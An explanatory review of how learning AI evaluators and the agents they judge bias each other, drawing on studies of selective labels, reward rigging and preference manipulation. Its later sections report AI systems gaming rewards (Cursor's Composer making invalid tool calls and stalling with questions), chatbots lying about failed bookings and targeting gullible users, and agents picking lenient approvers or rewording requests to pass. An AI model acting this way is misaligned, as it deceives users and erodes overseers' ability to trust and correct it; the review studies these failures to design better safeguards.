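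In *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, Denrell and March (2001) found that people and organisations that repeat whatever has worked become biased against options that at first look worse than they are, especially risky or new ones. They named this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat that sits on a hot stove lid and afterwards avoids cold ones too. Slower or less precise learning reduces the bias, but it also means staying longer with options that really are bad.

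This can happen even if the evaluator doesn't shut a kind out completely. In *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, Denrell (2024) considers a learner who takes fewer samples after a bad start but doesn't stop sampling. Payoffs have a true mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The learner takes two samples, then ten more if their average is positive but only one more if it is negative. The expected final average is −0.141, and the final average is negative 58.7% of the time.

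The bias arises because the later samples dilute a good start more than a bad one. If the first two payoffs average 1, the ten new samples bring the expected final average down to 2/12, or about 0.17. If the first two average −1, the single new sample brings it up only to −2/3. Denrell proves that the same bias affects learners who give recent payoffs more weight, so an evaluator that gradually reduces the weight of old verdicts is still biased. Learners who use Bayes' rule, and so allow for the small sample, have correct beliefs on average, but under normal distributions most of them still end up with a belief that is too low.

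*Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias and How to Correct for It* (Nie, Tian and colleagues, 2017) proves a similar result about averages in clinical trials and online tests that collect more data on whatever looks promising. A table of how often each kind of request turned out well would therefore tend to understate the true rates, even if every outcome were recorded correctly.

The bias changes direction if the learner takes more samples after a bad start. This matters for the company because its programmers judge requests that the evaluator refuses. Their verdicts can correct a wrong refusal, but the company can correct a wrong approval only if it notices the damage. Both kinds of mistake can go uncorrected, since many refusals never reach a programmer and many bad actions do no visible harm.

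### Learning from one side

Machine learning researchers call this problem one-sided feedback. *Learning the Truth From Only One Side of the Story* (Jiang, Jiang and Pacchiano, 2020) traces it to Helmbold and colleagues' work on "apple tasting", in which the learner finds out whether an apple is good only by biting into it. Helmbold's group suggested accepting some apparently bad cases at random, and doing so less often over time. In a later study of spam filters, Sculley found that random acceptance worked less well than a greedy strategy, which accepts whatever looks good and retrains on the results. So the problem need not be severe in every real data stream.

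Jiang and colleagues prove that the greedy strategy can still fail permanently. In their example, one case in ten belongs to a kind that shares no features with the rest, so labels on other cases carry no information about it. Its true value is slightly above the cutoff for acceptance. The learner starts with a random sample that includes some of these cases, but noise in their labels can put its estimate of their value just below the cutoff. It then rejects all cases of this kind, gets no more labels for them, and never changes its estimate. The expected loss grows in proportion to the total number of cases.

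Their remedy is to accept a case if its predicted value plus an allowance for uncertainty exceeds the cutoff. The allowance is large for unfamiliar cases and shrinks as labels arrive, so the learner rejects a kind of case only when it has good evidence against it. To reduce the average loss by a factor of ten, this method needs roughly 100 times as many cases. Under the bound they prove for a learner that trains once on an initial sample, that learner needs about 1,000 times as many. But the method relies on accepting doubtful cases, which may be fine for a command that creates a test branch. An evaluator shouldn't allow an upload just because the upload is unfamiliar.

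Permanently rejecting a kind of request can also be the right decision, even though it will sometimes be a mistake. In Wei (2020), *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem*, every case has the same unknown chance of success, and each acceptance brings a gain or a loss. If future gains count for less than present ones, the best policy accepts cases until the evidence is bad enough, then stops for good. This policy is lenient at first and becomes stricter as evidence accumulates. If gains count equally whenever they come, the best policies always keep some chance of accepting.

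It might therefore be acceptable for the evaluator to wrongly exclude 4% of kinds if bad actions do a lot of harm and the company doesn't expect to need those kinds for long. However, Wei assumes that the chance of success never changes. A company whose folders and projects change has reason to recheck even the kinds it was once right to refuse.

### Retraining on accepted cases alone

The convergence theorem for repeated retraining assumes that the company sees the correct answer, or at least its stand-in, for every case. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, drop this assumption. Each round of their model has five steps:

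1. The decision-maker deploys a model $\theta_t$.
2. The population responds, producing cases and correct answers $(X, Y)$ from the distribution $D(\theta_t)$.
3. The decision-maker sees every case $X$.
4. The model gives each case a score, and the decision-maker accepts it if the score reaches a threshold $\tau$.
5. The decision-maker learns $Y$ for the accepted cases only.

Retraining only on the accepted cases is simple, but it can end as far from the right model as the range of models permits. Valdrighi and colleagues show this with an example that has two kinds of case. The example has no performative effect, since the same cases and answers arrive whichever model is in use.

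Suppose that 90% of the company's requests are uploads, coded as $x = -1$, and 10% are branch deletions, coded as $x = 1$. All requests are acceptable. The evaluator has a single weight $\theta$ between 0 and $B$. It predicts that a request is acceptable with probability $\sigma(\theta x)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, and allows the request if $\theta x \ge 0$.

If the company knew the correct answer for every case, training would choose $\theta = 0$, which predicts 50% for both kinds and allows everything. A larger weight would improve the prediction for deletions but worsen it for the far more common uploads. If the company instead starts with any weight above zero, the evaluator refuses every upload, so the labels cover only deletions, all of which are acceptable. The best fit to those labels is the largest possible weight, $B$. Every later round produces the same labels,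 so the weight stays at $B$ and the evaluator keeps refusing every upload.

With $B = 5$, the evaluator's average loss is 0.007 on the requests it allows but 4.5 on all requests, compared with 0.69 for the right model. Every action it allows turns out well, so its record looks perfect, although it refuses 90% of requests for no good reason. The example relies on a very simple model that can't rate both deletions and uploads highly. A more flexible model could, but labels for deletions alone would not train it to rate uploads correctly.

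### Bounding what nobody has seen

Valdrighi and colleagues propose keeping the rejected cases in the training data and allowing for every answer they might plausibly have had. Let $\alpha(x)$ be the probability that case $x$ is acceptable. Nobody knows it for rejected cases, but suppose it lies between a lower limit $l(x)$ and an upper limit $u(x)$. With no information at all, these are 0 and 1. Let $\Delta$ be the loss if the case is acceptable minus the loss if it isn't. The expected loss is then

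$$\ell(x,0,\theta) + \alpha(x)\,\Delta$$

This is a straight line in $\alpha(x)$, so its largest value must be at one of the two limits. For rejected cases, training minimises a smooth function that always lies above that largest value:

$$\bar\ell(x,\theta) = \ell(x,0,\theta) + \log\left(e^{\,l(x)\Delta} + e^{\,u(x)\Delta}\right)$$

For accepted cases, it uses the ordinary loss on the known answer.

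The worst-case loss method guards against bad predictions rather than harmful actions, so it does not assume that rejected requests are dangerous. If a logistic model could set its prediction for one kind of request freely, limits of 0% and 100% would lead to a prediction of 50%, and limits of 10% and 30% would lead to about 21%. A company that allowed every request with a predicted probability of at least 50% could therefore allow requests it knew nothing about. It would need a higher threshold or a separate rule for dangerous actions.

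The method doesn't recover the missing answers, but it limits the damage from not having them. For a logistic model with features of size at most $R$ and a loss with curvature of at least $\gamma$, one round of retraining ends no further from the model that full labels would have produced than

$$\frac{R}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}\big[(1-O)\,(u(X)-l(X))\big]$$

Here $O$ is 1 for an accepted case and 0 for a rejected one. If the evaluator rejects 20% of requests and the limits for those requests are 0.1 apart on average, the expectation is 0.02. If nothing were known about the rejected requests, it would be 0.2.

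Retraining can carry this error into later rounds. Let $\kappa$ be the largest one-round error for any deployed model, and let $\eta$ be the factor by which retraining with full labels multiplies the distance between two models. If $\eta < 1$, the evaluator's distance from the stable model eventually falls to at most about $\kappa/(1-\eta)$. This bound is $2\kappa$ when $\eta = 0.5$ and $10\kappa$ when $\eta = 0.9$. The proof doesn't show that the evaluator settles, so it might keep moving within that distance.

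Valdrighi and colleagues narrow the limits by assuming that similar cases have similar probabilities of being acceptable. If the probability changes by at most $L_x$ per unit of distance between cases, the results for accepted cases also limit the probabilities for rejected cases near them. For example, if $L_x$ is 0.15 and 70% of one accepted kind of case are acceptable, a rejected case two units away must have a probability between 40% and 100%. The limits get tighter as successive models accept different kinds of case.

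The method was tested on simulated loans based on real data on credit scores and repayment. In each of 400 rounds, 100,000 people applied, and a logistic model accepted those with at least a 50% predicted chance of repaying. The deployed model then changed people's credit scores. Training also penalised differences in average scores between Black and white applicants, a penalty that can be calculated without repayment labels.

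By the end, the limits for rejected applicants averaged 16% and 24%. The method produced nearly the same loss as retraining with all the labels, and its final model was 0.212 from the stable one, closer than any of the alternatives. Pooling three rounds of accepted applicants did almost no better than using only the latest round. Pooling helped Wolf and colleagues, whose labeller judged cases regardless of their scores. But adding earlier rounds doesn't help with cases that no earlier model accepted.

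The main difficulty is estimating $L_x$, because accepted cases alone don't show how quickly the probability changes among rejected ones. In the main test, the researchers supplied the true value, 0.15. They also estimated it from 2,000 applicants accepted at random and got 0.287. With this overestimate, the final model was 0.363 away from the stable one, but the loss rose by only 0.001.

These results come from applicants described by a credit score and a group. A sensible measure of distance between the company's requests would be much harder to find. Changing one folder name can turn a harmless upload into a leak, so a valid $L_x$ might be so large that the limits stay close to 0 and 1. The simulation also used real repayments as labels, whereas labels based on programmers' approvals would be wrong for some of the accepted cases too.

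### When the evaluator's verdicts become labels

A company can make the problem worse by filling in missing feedback with the evaluator's own verdicts. It might record every allowed request that draws no complaint as an approval, and every refused request as a rejection. The history then looks complete, but most of it only repeats the evaluator's decisions.

A Pólya urn can model an evaluator that learns from its own verdicts. The urn holds balls of two colours, and someone repeatedly draws one at random and returns it with another of the same colour. Here the balls are the approvals and rejections on record for one kind of request. The evaluator approves each new request with a probability equal to the share of approvals, then adds its verdict to the record.

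Suppose the record starts with one approval and one rejection. Any particular sequence of $n$ new verdicts that contains $k$ approvals has the probability $k!\,(n-k)!/(n+1)!$, whatever their order. Since $n!/(k!\,(n-k)!)$ different sequences contain $k$ approvals, the probability of getting exactly $k$ is

$$P(k) = \frac{n!}{k!\,(n-k)!}\times\frac{k!\,(n-k)!}{(n+1)!} = \frac{1}{n+1}$$

After 100 verdicts, every number of approvals from 0 to 100 is equally likely. The approval rate settles because each new verdict changes it less than the one before, but it is equally likely to settle anywhere between 0 and 100%, whether or not the requests are acceptable. A chart would show the rate moving at first and then flattening, which would look reassuring.

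Starting with more human verdicts narrows the range of likely final rates. With 80 approvals and 20 rejections from people, the final rate would usually be within about four percentage points of 80%. But if the right rate later changed to 20%, the evaluator would stay near 80%. An evaluator that allowed every request with a score above one half would be even worse, because each verdict would push the score further in the same direction until it approached 0 or 100%.

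Adding a few human verdicts to such a record reduces the error very slowly. Suppose 5% of the entries are reliable human verdicts on randomly chosen requests and the other 95% are the evaluator's own. If every entry counts equally, the $n$th entry reduces the expected error by a fraction $0.05/n$, so the error shrinks roughly as $n^{-0.05}$. To halve it, the record would have to become $2^{20}$ times as long, or about a million times. The company should keep the evaluator's verdicts in the log but leave them out of the training labels, so that the human verdicts alone determine the score.

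*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign et al., 2017) uses an urn model to explain how software that assigns police patrols can keep sending them to the same neighbourhood. Each day, the colour of a ball drawn from the urn determines which of two areas the police visit. If they discover a crime there, another ball of that colour goes into the urn. When the areas have equal crime rates, the split of visits between them depends on chance, as in the evaluator's case. When the rates are 10% and 11%, the area with the higher rate ends up with all the visits, although it would get only 52% if visits were proportional to crime.

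The police in this model record only real crimes. The trouble is that the number of crimes they discover depends on how often they visit. Ensign and colleagues correct for this by discarding more of the records from the area that gets more visits. If the second area receives a share $s$ of the visits, the police keep each of its records with probability $1-s$, and each record from the first area with probability $s$. The areas then gain records at the rates

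$$0.11\,s\,(1-s) \quad\text{and}\quad 0.10\,(1-s)\,s$$

The number of visits cancels out, and the split settles at 11 to 10. Another option is to keep every record but weight it by one over the probability of a visit.

In simulations with crime data from Oakland, the busier of two areas should have received 56.7% of the visits in one comparison and 61.0% in another. The uncorrected model sent it more than these shares, while the corrected model settled near them. Including crimes reported by residents weakened the runaway effect but didn't remove it.

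The company could create a similar loop in its reviews if it sent reviewers wherever they had already found the most mistakes, because they would find more mistakes there and keep returning. It should instead compare mistakes found per review and make sure every kind of request gets some reviews. Programmers' complaints about wrong refusals would help, as residents' reports do, but programmers can't complain about refusals they don't see.

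### Reviewing a random sample of refusals

The most direct remedy is to have people review a random sample of refused requests. Wang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Scaling Toward AGI Depend on What System-1 Lets System-2 Execute?*, include this in their design for a lightweight predictor that decides which actions, such as an agent's tool calls, are worth the resources they use. The predictor learns from the actions it allows and from a small audit sample of those it blocks. They recommend loosening such a filter when its blocking hides evidence of its mistakes. Their paper proposes a general framework, so it doesn't show how large the audit sample needs to be for an evaluator that screens for danger.

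For the company, a 5% review of the 1,300 weekly refusals that nobody sees would yield 65 labels. At five minutes each, they would take an expert about five and a half hours. If 10% of those refusals are wrong, the choice of review rate would have these effects:

| Refusals reviewed | Labels a week | Expert hours a week | Margin of error after four weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 13 | 1.1 | ±8 percentage points |
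| 5% | 65 | 5.4 | ±4 percentage points |
| 20% | 260 | 21.7 | ±2 percentage points |

The margins are approximate 95% ranges for the overall share of wrong refusals. At 5%, the company would soon know whether it had a serious problem, but it would learn much less about any particular kind of request. A kind with ten unseen refusals a week would get one label every two weeks. Suppose 80% of these requests are acceptable, but the evaluator stopped accepting them after two bad cases. Bringing the average back above one half would take about four more labels, or eight weeks. Collecting as many random labels as Valdrighi and colleagues used to estimate $L_x$ would take 31 weeks.

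The company can review rare kinds of refusal more often, but it then has to weight the labels. If it reviews 5% of common refusals and 50% of rare ones, each label on a common refusal should count 20 times and each label on a rare one twice. It also needs to record these probabilities when it draws the sample, since it may change them later. Weighting makes the estimates noisier. If reviewers find seven mistakes among 65 common refusals, the estimate for the week is 140 mistakes, but two more or two fewer would move it by 40.

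No weighting can make up for cases that had no chance of being reviewed. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that standard corrections require every case to have some chance of being labeled, and also fail if people choose which cases to label for reasons the data doesn't record. The 1,000 verdicts the company already collects come from requests the agent couldn't work around. Nobody knows how likely each refusal was to be among them, so the company can't simply reweight those verdicts to represent the other refusals.

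### Letting some refused actions run

Allowing an action shows some of its effects, which a reviewer could otherwise only estimate. In *Fair Classification with Partial Feedback*, Keswani, Mehrotra and Celis (2024) propose a method that uses the trained classifier where it has enough labels and accepts some cases elsewhere to learn about them, while capping the expected share of bad cases among all those it accepts. An alternative is to accept everything at first, which produces good data but a burst of mistakes.

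Suppose the company allows 10,000 requests, of which 50 are bad, and will tolerate up to 1% being bad. It could then let 50 refused requests run even if all of them were bad. In tests on income and credit data, Keswani and colleagues found that this kind of exploration helped the classifier accept more of the people it should, with only a small loss in overall usefulness. But their cap counts all mistakes equally, even though deleting one customer database could do far more harm than creating fifty unnecessary test branches.

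The company should therefore let a refused action run only if it can undo the effects and keep them inside its own systems. Creating a branch or changing a file under version control would normally qualify. Deleting data without a backup, sending customer records outside the company, changing access rights or deploying to production would not, even if the company let only one in a thousand refused actions run. For these actions, a person should review the request without running it.

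When an expert reviews a rejected case that is never executed, the expert's judgement is used in place of the outcome. De-Arteaga and colleagues tested a similar substitution on the first hotline call about each of 47,305 children in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Child-protection workers decided which calls to investigate, and only investigated cases had a recorded outcome. Where a model gave a call less than a 5% chance of being investigated, the researchers used the workers' likely decision as the label.

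On the real data, this barely changed the measured accuracy. But in a partly artificial version of the data, a model trained only on known outcomes misjudged many of the calls that workers had confidently and correctly dismissed. Tests on cases with known outcomes didn't reveal the error. The method assumes that experts who consistently agree are right, so it would preserve any mistake they all share.

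For these reviews, the company would need people who judge more carefully than Anthropic's testers did. Reviewers should decide before seeing the evaluator's verdict. The log also has to record enough of the situation for them to judge it properly, such as what the folder contained at the time, because the agent will usually have moved on before anyone looks.

Even a carefully drawn sample can cover only the requests that the agent still makes. If the agent has learned that the evaluator refuses a certain kind of upload, it may stop asking, and reviewing 5% of refusals will then produce no new labels for that kind. The company can put old refused requests from its log back into the review queue, but they won't show what the agent would have asked for if the evaluator had been less strict.

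## How judged agents shape the evaluator, and how to limit it

A coding agent that stops asking for uploads changes the evaluator's data without modifying the evaluator directly. This can happen in three ways. Selection occurs when the company gives more work to agents whose requests pass, so those agents supply more of next week's requests. Adaptation occurs when an agent learns what the current evaluator accepts and changes its requests to suit. Optimization over the learning process occurs when an agent gains by changing what the evaluator will accept later, for instance by choosing whom to ask or winning over the people who answer.

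### Selection among agents

Suppose the company runs two versions of its coding agent that do equally good work. The evaluator allows 80% of one version's requests and 70% of the other's, only because the requests are worded differently. Each week the company divides the work in proportion to the number of requests each version had allowed the week before, so the ratio between their shares grows by a factor of 8/7. From an equal split, the favoured version has 79% of the work after ten weeks and 94% after 20. Neither version has changed, but the evaluator now learns almost entirely from one of them, and the company has few requests in the other wording to compare with the favoured version's.

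The company could prevent this with little extra effort by collecting the same number of human verdicts on each version, regardless of how much of the work that version does. This can't help with versions the company has already retired.

Selection can also favour agents that change their surroundings, even if developers train each agent only for immediate reward. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested this with a game where an agent plays against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers the agent's current reward by half a point and raises its next reward by a full point. An agent trained only on the current reward should always defect, and agents trained in the ordinary way almost always did. But always defecting averages −0.5 points a step, compared with 0 for always cooperating.

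The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many agents in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the agents often learned to cooperate. In the company's case, cooperating might mean working to make programmers more lenient, which slows the agent down today but gets more requests through next week. If one version happened to do this, it would win the company's comparisons and the company would copy it.

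Krueger and colleagues propose "context swapping", which moves agents between environments so that the benefit of an investment goes to whichever agent comes next. In the simple game it mostly worked, although small populations with very frequent selection still cooperated up to 20% of the time. It did not work well in a simulation of news recommendation, where the articles shown changed both readers' interests and who kept using the service. The company could rotate agent versions among teams of programmers, but these results are too mixed to justify relying on rotation.

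Setting the training algorithm to ignore future rewards is not enough either. Q-learning, a common method that estimates the value of each action, cooperated 80–90% of the time in three of five runs without any selection. An agent that cooperated on one step had usually cooperated on the step before, so Q-learning credited the current action with a reward that the previous action had produced.

### Adapting to an evaluator's quirks

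Economists and computer scientists have studied how people change what they report to an algorithm to get a better decision. Podimata (2025), in *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning*, reviews this work. In the usual model, an agent with true features $x$ reports $\hat{x}$ to a decision rule $f$ and gets

$$u(x,\hat{x};f) = \text{value}(\hat{x};f) - \text{cost}(x,\hat{x})$$

Suppose the evaluator allows requests that score at least 0.5, and rewording a request to raise its score by 0.1 takes exactly as much effort as permission is worth to the agent. The agent will then reword any request that scores between 0.4 and 0.5. The company can raise the threshold to 0.6 to refuse the same requests it did before the agent began rewording, provided the agent rewords every request near the threshold. A request that scores 0.55 would now be refused unless the agent reworded it.

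Agents that adapt to an evaluator can also improve. Podimata separates features that cause a good outcome from features that merely accompany it. An agent that adds the words "a backup exists" to a deletion request is gaming the evaluator, while one that makes the backup first makes the deletion safer. An evaluator that checks whether the backup exists will encourage the agent to make one. Most of this theory assumes that the agent knows the evaluator's rule, and a coding agent that receives a reason with every refusal can learn much of that rule.

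Adaptation also undermines the tests that showed the evaluator to be trustworthy. Dietz describes this in *LLM-Judge-as-a-System* for search engines and for systems that write answers from retrieved documents. Researchers validate an LLM judge by comparing its verdicts with those of human assessors on outputs from existing systems. Developers then build similar judges into new systems, for instance to rank documents or filter training data. People do judge the new systems to be better, but the systems' scores now partly reflect access to the judge's signal. In an extreme case, if someone defined the relevant documents as the top 20 from one ranking method, that method would get a perfect score.

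Dietz calls this a co-adaptation spiral. The company would start one if it let the coding agent consult a copy of the evaluator before submitting a request. Refusals would become rare, partly because the agent had dropped bad requests and partly because it had found wordings that the evaluator accepts. The company couldn't tell from the refusal rate how much of the decline was due to each.

Dietz argues that using several judges, hiding labels or varying the prompts gives little protection, because developers can build these measures into their systems too. Human judgement can't become a reusable component in the same way, so Dietz recommends that people judge outputs from current systems in every development cycle. This is a position paper with no new experiment, and it covers judges that don't learn from use. A judge that did learn would also be retrained on outputs already fitted to it,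 which gives the company another reason to collect new human verdicts whenever it replaces its agent.

### Blind spots that the agent inherits

In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) measured which of a judge's errors pass to a model trained on its verdicts. In 814 training runs, they taught two models with seven to eight billion parameters, Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1, to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know". An answer earned 1 if the grader accepted it and 0 if not, and "I don't know" earned 0.5. The graders included answer keys, LLM judges, and artificial graders with errors placed by hand.

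The effect of grader errors about single answers did not carry over to new questions. One artificial grader accepted wrong answers by an arbitrary rule with no pattern to learn. After a model trained against it, the grader accepted 83–85% of the model's wrong answers to the training questions but only 35–36% of those to new questions, the rate expected by chance.

Grading errors on some questions spread to others of the same kind. The 750 training questions included 12 about capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia, that Llama already answered correctly. Yue and Vance copied one judge's rejections and then changed only the verdicts on those 12. After training, Llama said "I don't know" to 5% of the other former-state capitals it had known before when the grader accepted all 12 answers, and to 90% when the grader rejected them all. With rejections copied from a stricter judge, rejecting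 only four of the 12 raised the figure from 31% to 85%.

The trained model could also be more extreme than its judge. One judge rejected 84% of Llama's correct answers about former states and 46% of those about present-day ones. The model it trained refused 89% and 5%, respectively. Llama could still produce most of the right answers. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", models trained by the strict judges gave the right answer for 95% of the former-state capitals they had refused.

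The loss didn't show in the overall figures. Per 100 new questions, models trained by judges withheld 25.5 answers they knew, compared with 26.6 for models that learned from random rejections to abstain equally often. But the judge-trained models concentrated their refusals on certain kinds of question. A majority vote of five judges didn't help, because the judges tended to reject the same correct answers.

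These judges were fixed, but an evaluator that learns in use would also lose the examples that could correct it. Suppose the evaluator wrongly refuses uploads to a partner's server. The agent makes 40 such requests a week, and reviewers check a random 5% of refusals, so they see two of these mistakes a week on average. The company then trains the agent on the evaluator's verdicts, and the agent stops attempting 90% of these uploads. Reviewers now see about one mistake every five weeks. The overall refusal rate also falls, which looks like progress.

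The mistake is now in both the evaluator and the agent, so the company would have to retrain both. If it corrected only the evaluator, the agent would still avoid making the requests.

Yue and Vance recommend checking a judge before training by having it score answers that the untrained model gives consistently, and counting the rejections for each kind of question. After training, developers should also count the model's refusals for each kind of question. The company could also give current tasks to an older version of its agent, without running its commands, and see which requests the new version no longer makes.

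Another of their remedies suits the company less well. They rewarded a model for giving the answer that most of its own samples had agreed on before training, which worked about as well as using an answer key and preserved about nine in ten of the capitals. Agreement among an agent's samples may show that the agent is sure of a fact, but not that a command is safe. We also don't know how far the main result extends beyond factual questions. In the researchers' one experiment on refusing requests, the judges' rejections did not concentrate on particular categories, so it couldn't test whether such a blind spot would spread.

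### Choosing who approves

So far the agent has responded to whatever standard the evaluator had. It has more to gain if it can affect the standard the evaluator learns next. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, analyse an agent that learns what to maximise while it is already acting. If we treat the evaluator's standard as the thing it learns, their definitions are:

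- Learning is riggable if the agent's choice of actions changes the standard it can expect to end up with.
- Learning is unriggable if the expected standard is the same whatever the agent does.
- Learning is uninfluenceable if facts outside the agent's control determine the standard, so that its actions can only reveal those facts.

In symbols, let $h$ be the full history of actions and observations, $\pi$ the agent's policy, and $e(h)$ the average standard learned from $h$. Learning is unriggable if, from any point in the history onward,

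$$\sum_h P(h \mid \pi)\, e(h)$$

is the same for every $\pi$. For uninfluenceable learning, let $\mu$ be a possible state of the world. The probability of a standard $R$ then has to have the form

$$P(R \mid h) = \sum_\mu P(R \mid \mu)\, P(\mu \mid h)$$

The history appears only in the second factor, where it provides evidence about the world.

In an example adapted from Armstrong and colleagues, the agent asks one of two programmers, Ana or Ben, whether it may upload build files to an outside server, and the evaluator adopts the answer as its standard.

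| What the agent knows | Chance of "yes" from Ana | Chance of "yes" from Ben | Type of learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana is lenient and Ben is strict | 100% | 0% | Riggable |
| One is lenient and one strict, but not which | 50% | 50% | Unriggable but influenceable |
| Both will report the same company policy, which it doesn't know | 50% | 50% | Uninfluenceable |

Suppose the agent can earn 10 points under the lenient standard and 1 under the strict one, which requires a slower method. In the riggable case, the agent will ask Ana because doing so gets it the lenient standard. It will ask even if waiting for her loses it a point under either standard, since 9 is still more than 1.

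In the unriggable case, the choice between Ana and Ben still determines the result, but the agent can't predict how. The agent may still be able to manipulate such learning. Armstrong and colleagues describe an agent that plays white or black in a chess game, depending on a coin flip, and is rewarded if its own side wins. Before the flip, it can swap the goals so that it is rewarded if its opponent wins. "White wins" and "black wins" each still have a 50% chance of becoming its goal, so the learning is unriggable, but the agent will make the swap because losing on purpose is easier than winning.

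An agent may also learn not to ask. In a small simulated world, Armstrong and colleagues trained an agent that could ask either of two parents which career to pursue. When both parents would have named the less rewarding career, the agent learned to avoid them and collected the reward for the other career. It scored −0.1 by the parents' standard, when it could have scored 0.9. Similarly, a coding agent that expected a strict answer would get more reward by avoiding its approvers.

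Their remedy is to define the standard by what would have happened under a fixed default policy $\pi_0$:

$$P(R \mid \mu) = \sum_h P(h \mid \pi_0, \mu)\, P(R \mid h)$$

If the default is to ask Ben, the right standard is whatever Ben would have said. The agent may still ask Ana, but doing so no longer changes the standard. In one version of the simulation, each parent was equally likely to name either career, independently of the other parent. The ordinary agent asked whichever parent was nearer and scored an average of 2.45 by the designated parent's standard. The counterfactual agent went to the designated parent and scored 5.0.

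This remedy treats the default as correct by definition, so if Ben is careless, the standard will be too. It also requires inferring what Ben would have said and fully defining the process in advance. Armstrong and colleagues warn that a process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. Learning evaluators can usually be modified in this way.

The company can still approximate part of the remedy by assigning approvers itself, using a schedule the agent can't see or change. If a coin flip sends each request to Ana or Ben, the agent can no longer raise its chances of approval by picking Ana. But it still decides what to request, when to request it, and how to describe it.

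### Incentives to change people

An agent that can't choose its approver may still gain by changing the approver's mind. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models this with a reward that depends on a person's current state $\theta$, which includes their beliefs and preferences. The AI's actions can change $\theta$. In the paper's example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob dislikes this at first, so the AI loses 100 points, but he becomes a believer and then gives it 100 points each time. An AI that maximises Bob's ratings over three or more steps will convert him.

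Rewarding the AI only for the current step would prevent this, because the conversion brings a benefit only later, but it would not prevent influence that works immediately. A clickbait headline gets clicks immediately and reduces trust only later, so a recommender that ignores the future will keep using clickbait, while one that plans ahead may stop. If the company trained the agent only on whether the current request is approved, the agent would no longer benefit from gradually winning over programmers, but the training would still reward a misleading description that gets the request approved.

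Using people's original preferences as a fixed target has other problems. If Bob is already a believer when the developers record his preferences, the AI will try to keep him that way. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in and point out that regular retraining may not end it, since Bob will give the same answers when the developers ask again. The same would apply to a programmer who has come to approve everything.

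The paper compares eight possible objectives and finds flaws in all of them. One of its own proposals allows the AI to influence someone only if every version of that person, before and after, would prefer the result to having no AI. This rules out the worst manipulation, but in some of the paper's examples the AI's only option is then to do nothing.

Another approach is to estimate the influence before deployment. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) trained a model on past interactions to predict how users' preferences would change under a new recommender. They penalised recommenders for moving people far from "safe shifts", such as the changes expected if people saw random items. By this measure, a recommender trained for long-term engagement was 35% worse than one that ignored the future, which was 40% worse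 than one trained with the penalty. All the users were simulated, and the penalty would also discourage good influence, such as teaching programmers to notice dangerous commands.

### What training on user feedback can teach an agent

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested whether such incentives produce manipulation. They repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small, safety-trained chatbot model, on its best- and worst-rated conversations. Other language models simulated the users and rated the conversations.

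| Setting | What tended to earn good ratings | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-like conversations | Support for a harmful wish, such as taking drugs | To encourage it |
| Travel and other bookings | Not mentioning that the booking had failed | To claim success or discourage the booking |
| Advice on a risky action | The user taking the action and enjoying it | To leave out the drawbacks |
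| Political questions | Agreement with the user | To agree even with extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. It also appeared in Google's Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

In these tests every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour. For the therapy setting, Williams and colleagues also tried a population in which only 2% did. The chatbot learned to recognise those users from their background descriptions and to encourage harmful behaviour only with them. It did so even when the descriptions didn't say the users were gullible.

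A company could easily miss this. If 2% of the 1,000 weekly verdicts came from easily persuaded programmers, changing all 20 from rejections to approvals would raise the approval rate by only two percentage points. A random review of 65 cases would have a 27% chance of including none of them.

Attempts to prevent the behaviour had limited success. The researchers mixed standard safety examples into the training data, in proportions of up to 75%. This improved the chatbot's scores on safety tests but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. They also used a second language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but in the booking setting the chatbot stopped lying about success and learned to talk users out of booking, which the second model was less likely to catch. Scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language often did not change.

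These results date from 2024, the models were small by today's standards, and the researchers designed the simulated users to reward bad behaviour. The results show what training on such feedback can do, but they don't measure how often real users give it. OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update in April 2025 was a milder case involving real users.

*LLM Hypnosis* (2025) found that a small amount of malicious feedback from ordinary users was enough to make a model trained on it spread false information. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) trained a reward model on "Love Reactions" from real users. Its predictions of how often people would give these reactions after ten past updates correlated with the actual rates at 0.95. But the reward model mainly measured positive tone, and the paper advises using it only alongside checks of helpfulness, accuracy and safety.

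### Cursor's five-hour training cycle

Cursor trains its coding agent, Composer, on real users' reactions. As Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, the company collects billions of tokens (small pieces of text) from interactions with the current version, turns users' responses into rewards and updates the model's weights. It then tests the updated model for serious regressions before releasing it. The cycle takes about five hours.

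Composer learned to exploit two errors in its reward. In one case, Cursor discarded examples in which the agent made an invalid tool call, such as a malformed command, so the agent learned to avoid penalties by making invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting these calls as failures. The company's evaluator could have a similar gap if its training data left out refused requests that the agent works around.

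Part of the reward also depended on the edits Composer made. Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. It would have ended up editing far less often if Cursor hadn't noticed the trend in its monitoring and changed the reward.

Composer is the judged agent, and its evaluator does not learn on its own because engineers revise the reward. An evaluator that revised itself from users' approvals might have made the second problem worse, because users have little reason to reject a polite question and the evaluator could have learned to score questions even higher.

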